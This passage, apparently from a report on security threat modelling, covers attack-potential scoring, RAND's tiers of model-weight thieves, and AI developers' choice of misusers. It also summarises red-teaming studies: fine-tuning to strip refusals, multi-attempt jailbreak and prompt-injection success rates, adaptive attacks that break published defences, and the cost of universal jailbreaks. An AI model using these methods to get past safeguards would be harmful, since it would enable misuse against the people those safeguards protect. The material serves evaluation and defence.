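The number of copies is only a rough guide to the total resources needed, because the methods also differ in other steps. Researchers have since found ways to avoid most of the copying, so protecting against a malicious adversary takes far fewer resources than it did.

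Whether the covert assumption is good enough depends on what happens to a cheat. If cheating brings a gain *G* when it succeeds and a loss *L* when somebody detects it, it pays only if

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,G > \varepsilon L.$$

With two copies, cheating is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the loss from being caught. With ten, the gain must be more than nine times the loss. A hospital that would lose its licence will probably not cheat, but someone who takes part under a false name and loses nothing when caught will cheat whatever ε is, as long as there is some chance of success.

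Even methods designed for malicious adversaries cannot, in general, guarantee that both parties to a two-party computation will get the result, because one may stop as soon as it has learned enough. Richard Cleve proved this in 1986. Designers usually keep the strong adversary and accept a weaker goal, promising only that a cheat can't learn the other party's data or make it accept a wrong answer.

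### Scoring an attack on a product

A proof about an encryption method doesn't cover the bank card or door lock that contains it. Governments and companies often rely on a Common Criteria certificate, backed by an evaluation laboratory's tests, when they buy such products. Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators grade the attacker that a product withstands by adding up points for what an attack requires. This is the newest edition on Common Criteria's *Publications* page, but ISO/IEC have issued a newer edition of their own (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, 2026).

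| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity (access or samples needed) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
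| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made types 9 |

An attacker with Basic potential could carry out an attack that totals 9 points or fewer. Attacks that total 10–13 points require Enhanced-Basic potential, those with 14–19 require Moderate, and those with 20–24 require High. Attacks with 25 points or more are Beyond High. A product passes at a given grade only if the evaluators find no working attack that an attacker of that grade could carry out.

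Suppose an evaluator finds a way to open an electronic lock. The attack takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4), using about fifty sample locks (4), specialised equipment (4) and documents that the maker shares with suppliers in confidence (3). The total is 21, so the lock fails against a High attacker but may still pass against a Moderate one. If the documents then leak onto the internet, the score falls to 18 and the same lock also fails against a Moderate attacker.

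This table adds 11 points if an attack requires critical knowledge of the design, whereas Kerckhoffs would have added none. An attack that otherwise scores 9, within a Basic attacker's reach, therefore scores 20 and requires a High attacker. Some credit is reasonable because stealing closely guarded documents takes effort, but a single leak can remove all 11 points from every unit sold.

The scores also involve judgement. The Common Criteria manual includes an example in which an attacker guesses a four-digit pass number. With 5,026 allowed numbers and 60 guesses an hour, an average attack takes about 42 hours. The manual gives this 1 point, but its table seems to give 2, one for taking up to a week and one for needing easy access. The attack is trivial either way, but one point could decide the result for a product near a boundary. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven"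 and may need adjusting for different technologies. Smart cards have their own table. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body, a card needs at least 31 points to count as resistant to High attackers.

A certificate gives little information about attackers above the level tested. A test for resistance to Basic attackers doesn't cover attacks that need Moderate potential, according to FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose certification scheme applies the method. The points also don't measure how likely an attack is. The Common Criteria include motivation in an attacker's potential but leave it out of the table, partly because motivation is hard to turn into a probability.

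### Five tiers of weight thief

Someone who steals an AI model's weights can run the model without any of its developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND graded the possible thieves after interviewing 32 experts. It describes each tier, or operational capacity (OC), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tiers for the theft of research ideas.

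| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack tools and systems |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
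| OC4, leading cyber institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top institution's top priority | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The tiers are simpler to use than a points table, and some AI developers refer to them in their safety policies. Their drawback is that they rank different kinds of attackers on a single scale. A disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang are both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, but the defences only partly overlap. RAND therefore recommends the measures needed for both.

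The budgets can also understate what a state can do, because they cover one operation and the state may already own what it needs. An agency that spent $500,000 developing a hacking tool for an earlier operation can use it again for very little, so a company may be vulnerable to that tool even if the new operation's budget is far below $500,000.

Each tier has a matching security level. At level 5, the company would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that run its public service. It would supervise everyone with access to the weights, and make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. It would need eight independent layers of security, compared with two at level 3 and four at level 4. If the isolated network had a critical fault, engineers could not connect an outside device to find the cause.

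RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed that the White House coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations to make level 5 achievable. Protecting research ideas at the two highest levels interferes with ordinary work even more than protecting weights does, because researchers carry the ideas in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication among the measures, and suggest that a company might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

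Experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company therefore has much weaker evidence for deciding whether to pay for level 5 than for level 2.

### The case against unlimited pessimism

Disagreement of this kind is hard to settle. In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out that a successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that a particular precaution is necessary. For example, if an expert says that people must change their passwords every 90 days to be safe, someone who has kept the same password for ten years without trouble doesn't disprove it, because they could still be attacked later.

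Herley concluded that precautions accumulate because a new attack, or even speculation about one, is a reason to add a precaution, but no observation is a reason to drop one. People also have no systematic way to decide which precautions matter most, so they compare assumptions instead.

Specifying the adversary answers part of this objection. A company can hire ten professionals, give them $1 million and several months, and see whether they get in. It can then remove one precaution and let them try again. If they fail both times, that is some evidence, though not proof, that the precaution is unnecessary against OC3. Organisations do sometimes drop precautions after measuring their effects. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST advised against routine password changes, after studies found that people tended to change the old password only slightly and predictably.

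In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users get through each year unharmed, if security is only as good as its weakest point and most users have obvious weak points. They answered that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Some people use their dog's name as a password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts are worth.

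If a share *p* of people have the weakness, each successful attack earns *G*, and trying one person costs *C*, the attack pays only when

$$pG > C.$$

Suppose one customer in a hundred uses their dog's name as a password, a criminal can take $200 from an account, and each dog's name takes $5 of work to find. The criminal would spend $500 for every $200 earned, so nobody attacks, and even the customers with bad passwords are safe. A worst-case analysis would call for all the customers with bad passwords to change them.

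This argument works best for the casual misuser and other attackers who want easy gains from many targets. A foreign agency that wants one company's weights can spend $1 billion to get them if they are worth that much to it, without needing to make a profit across a thousand companies.

### Attackers adapt and attacks get cheaper

A lack of visible harm is also weaker evidence than it looks. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. This is less of a problem for Florêncio and Herley's argument, because people usually notice when money disappears from their bank accounts. Theft of model weights is harder to notice because the originals stay on the company's servers.

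Attackers also change their approach when a defence improves. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that testers should examine an AI system as a whole, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or through ordinary software. Somebody who can't break a 128-bit key may trick an employee into handing it over. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even an OC1 amateur could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A company that pays for level 5 protection against one kind of attack may still lose its secrets to an amateur if it neglects these weaknesses.

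An attack that only a state can carry out today may be possible for criminals a few years later. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and then lost control of. In the Common Criteria table, an attack that once required an expert loses its points for expertise, and most of its points for time, when a free program lets a layman carry it out in a day.

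AI lowers the cost further, and Sinha and colleagues note that real attackers already use it to automate parts of their work. RAND's tiers cover this because they describe operations *comparable* to those of a given number of people. One person whose software does the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3, and a company that counts only human attackers would place that person too low.

Falling costs can also suddenly end the safety that Florêncio and Herley describe. In the example of the dogs' names, attacks become profitable when the cost per customer drops below $2, so a fall from $2.10 to $1.90 takes a sensible criminal from attacking nobody to having reason to attack every customer. The bank's earlier records would contain no sign of the change, so a bank that relies on attacks being unprofitable has to track what they cost.

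## Choosing which human misusers an AI developer plans for

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has to consider people who want the model's help in harming others, and they could be anyone from a teenager to a government laboratory. A dozen developers have published safety policies that promise stronger protections once a model can do certain dangerous things. Many of these policies define those abilities partly by whom the model could help, so a developer's choice of misuser affects when the protections begin.

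### Whom the policies name

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), written for a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies on cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the policies stood on 21 April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Microsoft described a "low-skilled actor" and Amazon a "moderately skilled" one, though Amazon added that this might mean an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

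Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gave the most specific description. In its 2024 policy, the company imagined a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack against critical infrastructure.

Four larger developers use these descriptions:

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber-attacks |
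|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For known weapons, people with a basic technical background; for novel ones, a "well-resourced team" | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI | For known threats, a novice with a basic relevant background; for novel ones, an expert | Small organisations |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta | From small cells of low or moderate skill to a group with extensive resources | No attacker, but a comparison with expert teams that need a month or more |

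Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) and, for small organisations, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). OpenAI published the newer document in May to meet legal requirements and still calls the older one the foundation of its approach. The wording for Google DeepMind and Meta is what Zhang found in April.

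Anthropic's policy shows how little an outsider can learn from a label. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example of who might use a model to make novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The team is now "well-resourced", and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. That sounds like a stronger adversary, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is, because the February version gave no figures.

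Anthropic also assumes stronger adversaries as models become more capable. If a model could help with known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against individuals and fairly small teams. If a model could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends guarding against users backed by leading states and against the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

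A policy that describes the attacker well is still imprecise if the rest of it is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

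### Why a realistic test needs a particular attacker

Most developers say they want realistic tests. According to Zhang, Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of the elicitation it expects from misusers. Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools or more attempts.

Zhang objects that a test can only be realistic for a particular attacker. For Anthropic, "well-resourced" can mean a few million dollars, whereas RAND's strongest attackers have $1 billion. A test with a $2 million budget might represent the first kind of attacker well, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it about the second. If a policy contains only the label "well-resourced", neither a critic nor the developer can show whether the test was realistic.

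Magic's description is specific enough to argue about with evidence. A reviewer can ask whether the testers had three months and $1 million, and whether students ever have that much to spend. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000 in today's money, far less than Magic's student has. Magic could reply that a criminal gang might fund the student, or that computing will get cheaper.

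### Six attributes of a misuser

Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column of this table applies them to the persistent group from the screening example.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Persistent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types requests into existing products | Makes breakthroughs that experts thought impossible | Lowest tier, but practised |
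| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | One person or a few, doing everything | An institution of 100 or more | Four to twelve people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities | What anyone can get |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
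| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months |

The original description of the group included only that it had many accounts and several months, and that its members compared notes. Those details establish how much time the group has and suggest how organised it is, but the developer has to decide the rest. Limited knowledge fits the earlier assumption that the group could do no harm without the service, since experts could probably do some. The budget has to cover the accounts. Somebody who thinks the group would recruit a specialist can now object to one line of the table without disputing the others.

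Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, and many can't be ranked against each other. One of Zhang's examples is a lone graduate researcher with relevant training and several months, but less than $1,000. Another is a gang of five criminals who are good with AI and have up to $1 million, but know little about their target and want results within a week. A policy might call both "moderately capable". The researcher mostly needs help with planning, while the gang needs knowledge, so a test designed for one could miss how the model helps the other.

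An attacker's knowledge also determines how much the model must supply. Suppose a harmful project takes ten skills, of which a novice has three, a half-trained person eight and an expert all ten. A model that can supply any four missing skills lets the half-trained person succeed, leaves the novice three short and adds nothing for the expert. A developer who tests only novices and experts would find no danger. OpenAI pairs novices with known threats and experts with novel ones, so a half-trained person who wants to create a known threat falls between its two thresholds.

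The six attributes don't make a complete threat model because they leave out the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the protections, and how many accounts the attacker controls. The number of accounts matters a great deal for the persistent group. Some tiers also rest on limited evidence. Zhang based the time tiers partly on a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates, and describes the top money tier as preliminary. Most of the 12,500 combinations probably don't match any real attacker, so developers still need something like the IAEA's rule that an adversary's traits must be able to occur together.

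### How the attacker determines the test

Once the developer has chosen an attacker, many decisions about the test follow. Compare the persistent group, which uses a hosted service, with a team that has a few million dollars and a model it can download:

| Decision | Persistent group | Team with millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A few people with basic scientific training, who share what they learn | Machine-learning engineers and specialists in the field |
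| How long they have | Months, or a shorter period after practice | Months, including time to retrain the model |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the service offers it | Yes |
| Equipment | Ordinary computers and public software | A large computing cluster |
| Number of attempts | As many as the accounts and $50,000 allow | As many as the computing budget allows |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. An attacker can use it to remove a model's refusals or to improve its skills in one field.

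Developers need to take some care over the length of a test, because few can wait six months for one. Zhang points out that participants may start a test by getting used to an unfamiliar environment. A real attacker with months to work would soon get past this stage, so a one-day test without practice may understate what such an attacker could do. Evaluators can also give participants the answers to steps the imagined attacker could already complete, so that failing those steps doesn't hide how much the model helps with later ones.

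The number of attempts can change a result completely. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If the model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Evaluators might therefore call the same model harmless or dangerous depending on how many attempts they allow.

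How many attempts an attacker can make depends on the situation as well as money. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) estimated that an OpenAI model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles in a test set. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage this many when searching published software for flaws, where failures go unnoticed. Someone trying to stay hidden inside a company's live network probably couldn't, because each failure might give them away.

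### What an uplift study measures

The most direct way to measure what a model adds is a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. Zhang describes one from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices worked on biosecurity knowledge questions, some with access to several leading AI models and the others with only ordinary internet search. The group with AI was about four times more accurate.

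These participants represent an attacker with little specialist knowledge and no unusual equipment, so they can reasonably stand in for the novice in OpenAI's threshold or the person with a basic technical background in Anthropic's. A developer can infer much less from them about the persistent group, whose members have months to learn from each other, and almost nothing about a team of recent PhDs, who could answer many of the questions unaided.

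The ratio is also hard to turn into an estimate of risk. A rise from 5% to 20% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but only the second would make a novice right most of the time. Answering questions is easier than carrying out a project, which may depend on practical skill and materials. Because participants could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the result doesn't show what any single developer would prevent by withholding its own model. On the other hand, both of those models are from 2025, and people using newer ones might do better.

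### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers keeps some control after release. It can watch for misuse, close accounts, improve the screening or withdraw the model. If the persistent group finds a way through in March, the developer may be able to block it in April.

None of this works once people can download the weights. In the screening example, neither light nor strict screening would apply, because users would run the model on their own machines. The group would no longer need many accounts, and nobody would see its failed attempts. It could also fine-tune the model or download a version that somebody else had altered. The developer can't take the model back, so it has to plan for anyone who might use it in later years, with whatever methods they have by then.

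A hosted model can end up in the same position if somebody steals its weights. According to Zhang, Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to match the ability of RAND's OC3 groups to steal it. This may be true of direct theft, but a more capable thief could publish or sell the weights, and less capable people could then get the model without stealing it themselves.

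### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it had to choose which human misusers to plan for. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how reliably the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a determined attacker would alter the model first. They therefore altered it themselves.

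OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This limit makes sense if the aim is to measure marginal harm, since a team that could build its own model would have little need for OpenAI's.

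The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, without losing its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to improve its skills in biology and hacking. They compared the results with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields.

In biology the extra training helped a good deal, partly because the model no longer refused. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

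The extra training made little difference in hacking. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, which training on hacking puzzles didn't fix.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI went on to release.

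OpenAI was judging its own product, but it chose a far stronger attacker than a refusal test would have and published the study's main weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model, and the study may have underestimated the total harm it could do. They also altered only OpenAI's model, not its rivals, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of other open models than it was. The study may therefore have overestimated the model's marginal harm.

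The hacking results are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above High, in its forthcoming model Astra.

Open models have improved too. Zhang reports that DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 led in web search and browsing when it came out in January 2026. Developers of open models can do the least about misuse after a release, yet major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not described publicly the attackers they plan for. They may run tests like OpenAI's in private, but outsiders have no stated attacker to judge them against.

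### How far above the expected attacker to test

Suppose a developer has chosen to plan for the persistent group, which has a budget of $50,000. The developer could spend $50,000 on elicitation when it tests the model, or much more.

The main reason to put more effort into elicitation is that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators also miss techniques that already exist. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic ones, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Zhang cites work by the AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with tight limits on text underestimated what models could do.

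The size of the margin should depend on how soon the developer can change its mind. If the cost of getting a given performance out of a model falls by a factor *r* each year, and the developer can't revisit its decision for *T* years, then to represent an attacker with budget *B* the test needs a budget of

$$B_{\text{test}} = B \times r^{\,T}.$$

Suppose the persistent group has $50,000 and costs fall tenfold each year. A developer that hosts the model and retests it every six months would need a test budget of about $158,000 to represent that group at the end of each period. A developer that publishes the weights, and expects people to use them for two years, would need $5 million. If the release is permanent, a test budget in the millions can reasonably represent an attacker with $50,000. The tenfold figure is invented, and a developer would have to defend its own estimate.

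The argument against a large margin is that it harms legitimate users. If the $5 million test finds a danger, a developer with a hosted model can respond with stricter screening, which blocks some legitimate requests. A developer of an open model may have to withhold the weights. Hospitals that wanted to run the model on their own computers for privacy, and researchers who wanted to study it, would then have to do without it. If attackers can already download something nearly as good, withholding the model makes the public very little safer.

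Margins also multiply when several people add them separately. Suppose one team triples the attacker's budget and another assumes costs will fall three times as far as expected. If both adjustments raise the test budget in proportion, the test represents an attacker nine times as rich as expected. Managers may then add another margin when they read the result. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as dangerous when it couldn't rule the danger out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed the threshold. Each margin may be sensible on its own, but somebody has to check whether the combined margin is too.

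A developer can reduce the conflict by testing at several budgets and recording each result. If a model becomes dangerous only with $1 million of extra training, managers can decide separately whether anyone with $1 million would want to do that training and whether they have an equally good alternative. A single test at $5 million would show that the model can be made dangerous, but not whether someone with less money could do it.

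Counting only marginal harm can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten developers in turn release an open model that scores three points higher on a dangerous skill than the best one before it, attackers end up with a model that scores thirty points higher, though each developer added only three. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers of open models to consider total as well as marginal risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly worried that companies that measure their risk against competitors could all weaken their standards.

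Anthropic allows itself to argue from marginal risk under certain conditions. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on this argument, it must describe how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must join the chief executive in approving the risk report.

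Another remedy is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, the tenth developer in the example has to count all thirty points. But that developer may then withhold a model from honest users even though attackers can already download one that scores twenty-seven.

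## Deciding how hard the test attacker may try

A developer who plans for the persistent group, which has up to $50,000 and several months, still has to decide how a test should imitate it. The result depends on how many attempts the test attacker gets, whether the attacker may change approach after a failure, and how capable the attacker is at the start. Even a poorly protected model can look safe if the attacker is weak, gets few attempts, and can't change approach.

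### From one attempt to a hundred

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to get a model past its safeguards. Gray Swan, a testing company, keeps a public record of such attempts called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to the tracker, a single attempt in November 2026 had a 1.4% chance of getting GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help with chemical misuse. If attempts are independent, the earlier formula gives a 13% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, about 50% in fifty and 76% in a hundred.

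The 76% assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, so it isn't a forecast. The 1.4% is an average over many test requests, and some may be far easier to get answered than others. Depending on how much the requests differ, a hundred attempts at each could break anywhere from 1.4% to 76% of them. The figure would be 1.4% if that share of requests succeeded every time and the rest never did, and 76% if every request had the same 1.4% chance on each attempt. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from failures, or lower if the developer notices them and closes the account.

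Some published results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, show the size of the gap. The figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from results quoted in Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

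| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in several attempts | What independence would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |

A simple mixture of easy and impossible cases reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures almost exactly. If 63% of the test cases can be broken with a 7.5% chance per attempt and the other 37% never can, the success rates are 4.7% in one attempt, 34% in ten and 63% in a hundred. Other mixtures might fit equally well, and the fit doesn't show that the remaining 37% are safe, because a different attacker might break cases that withstood a hundred attempts of this kind.

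Extra attempts help an attacker only where there is a weakness to find. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on. VentureBeat also compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, and only Anthropic's showed how success rose with the number of attempts.

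Tests with many attempts can also make a model look worse than it is. Evaluators usually have another AI model judge whether each answer was harmful, and the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) therefore recommends checking apparent successes by hand. It also reports that the success rate of one attack on one model ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable test setups. A difference of a few points between two defences may therefore mean nothing unless the same people tested both in the same way.

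### Letting the attacker adapt

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, so, like Garak, they never react to a refusal. A real attacker who sees one approach fail will try another, so even a very long run of failures is weak evidence about such an attacker. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. If the next attempt came from the same mix as those 6,000, we could be 95% confident that its chance of success was below 0.05%. But Willison pointed out that the failures don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. He thought developers had made these attacks much harder, but he still advised against using an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

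Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured how much adaptation matters by retesting twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had tested with fixed lists of attacks, or with automated searches that used little computing power and were not tailored to the defence.

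In the retest, automated attackers used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, and had plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people attacked some of the same defences. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. One defence had let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive search got through it 96% of the time.

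These attackers didn't need enormous numbers of attempts. In the prompt injection tests, one automated search could make up to 800 attempts at each case, but when it succeeded it typically needed between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. The persistent group could easily make that many attempts by hand.

Collectively, people did better than the search. On 29 cases that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while in every case at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours the people because it sets a whole crowd against a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. In one challenge, only 0.2% of the entries against a version of GPT-5 Mini worked, yet someone eventually beat every challenge. The reported success rate therefore depends heavily on the measure,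 since an evaluator could truthfully report 0.2% by counting successful entries or 100% by counting beaten challenges.

The retest fits other evidence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, a smaller study from earlier in 2025, designed a separate attack for each of eight defences and broke them all. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its Gemini models, describes tests whose attacks aren't adapted to the defence as a useful baseline, but one that can overestimate security.

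This does not prove that every defence will fail. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads anything untrustworthy, because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against these. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it can know what to do about it. Surviving a test does not prove that a defence is secure either, as Herley pointed out about security in general.

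Nasr and colleagues also didn't try to measure how much a successful attack costs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI built a toolkit that combined known types of attack in many ways. They then estimated what an attacker using it would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field they tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

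A price in dollars is easier to compare with a threat model than a success rate is. A casual misuser could afford the attack on Grok. The persistent group might have $50,000, so the results for the two strongest models don't show that either would withstand that group. The headline prices are also for an attacker who puts in little effort and doesn't refine what works. For some models, adding expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

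### Raising the attacker's ability

Attackers vary greatly in how often they succeed. Gray Swan reports that in its public competitions, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever got past a model's safeguards, but together they did so 157,308 times. Some of the others may have tried only briefly, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who hired five of these participants at random could easily end up with no skilled attackers.

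Researchers have tried to predict the success of attacks with scaling laws, formulas for how a result changes as some quantity grows. Earlier scaling laws related the success of jailbreaks to the number of attempts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) instead related it to how capable the attacker is compared with the target. They used AI models as attackers because they could measure both sides on the same scale.

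They tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. To stop the attacking models from refusing to take part, they first removed their safety training. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is *a* and the target's is *t*, both written as fractions, the capability gap is

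$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the predicted success rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\delta)}},$$

where α and β are numbers fitted separately for each target. A positive gap means that the attacker is the more capable of the two.

For example, if the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 80%, the gap is −0.98. With invented values of α = 0 and β = 2, the attacker would succeed 12% of the time. If the attacker also scored 80%, the gap would be zero and it would succeed half the time, even though the target's safeguards were the same.

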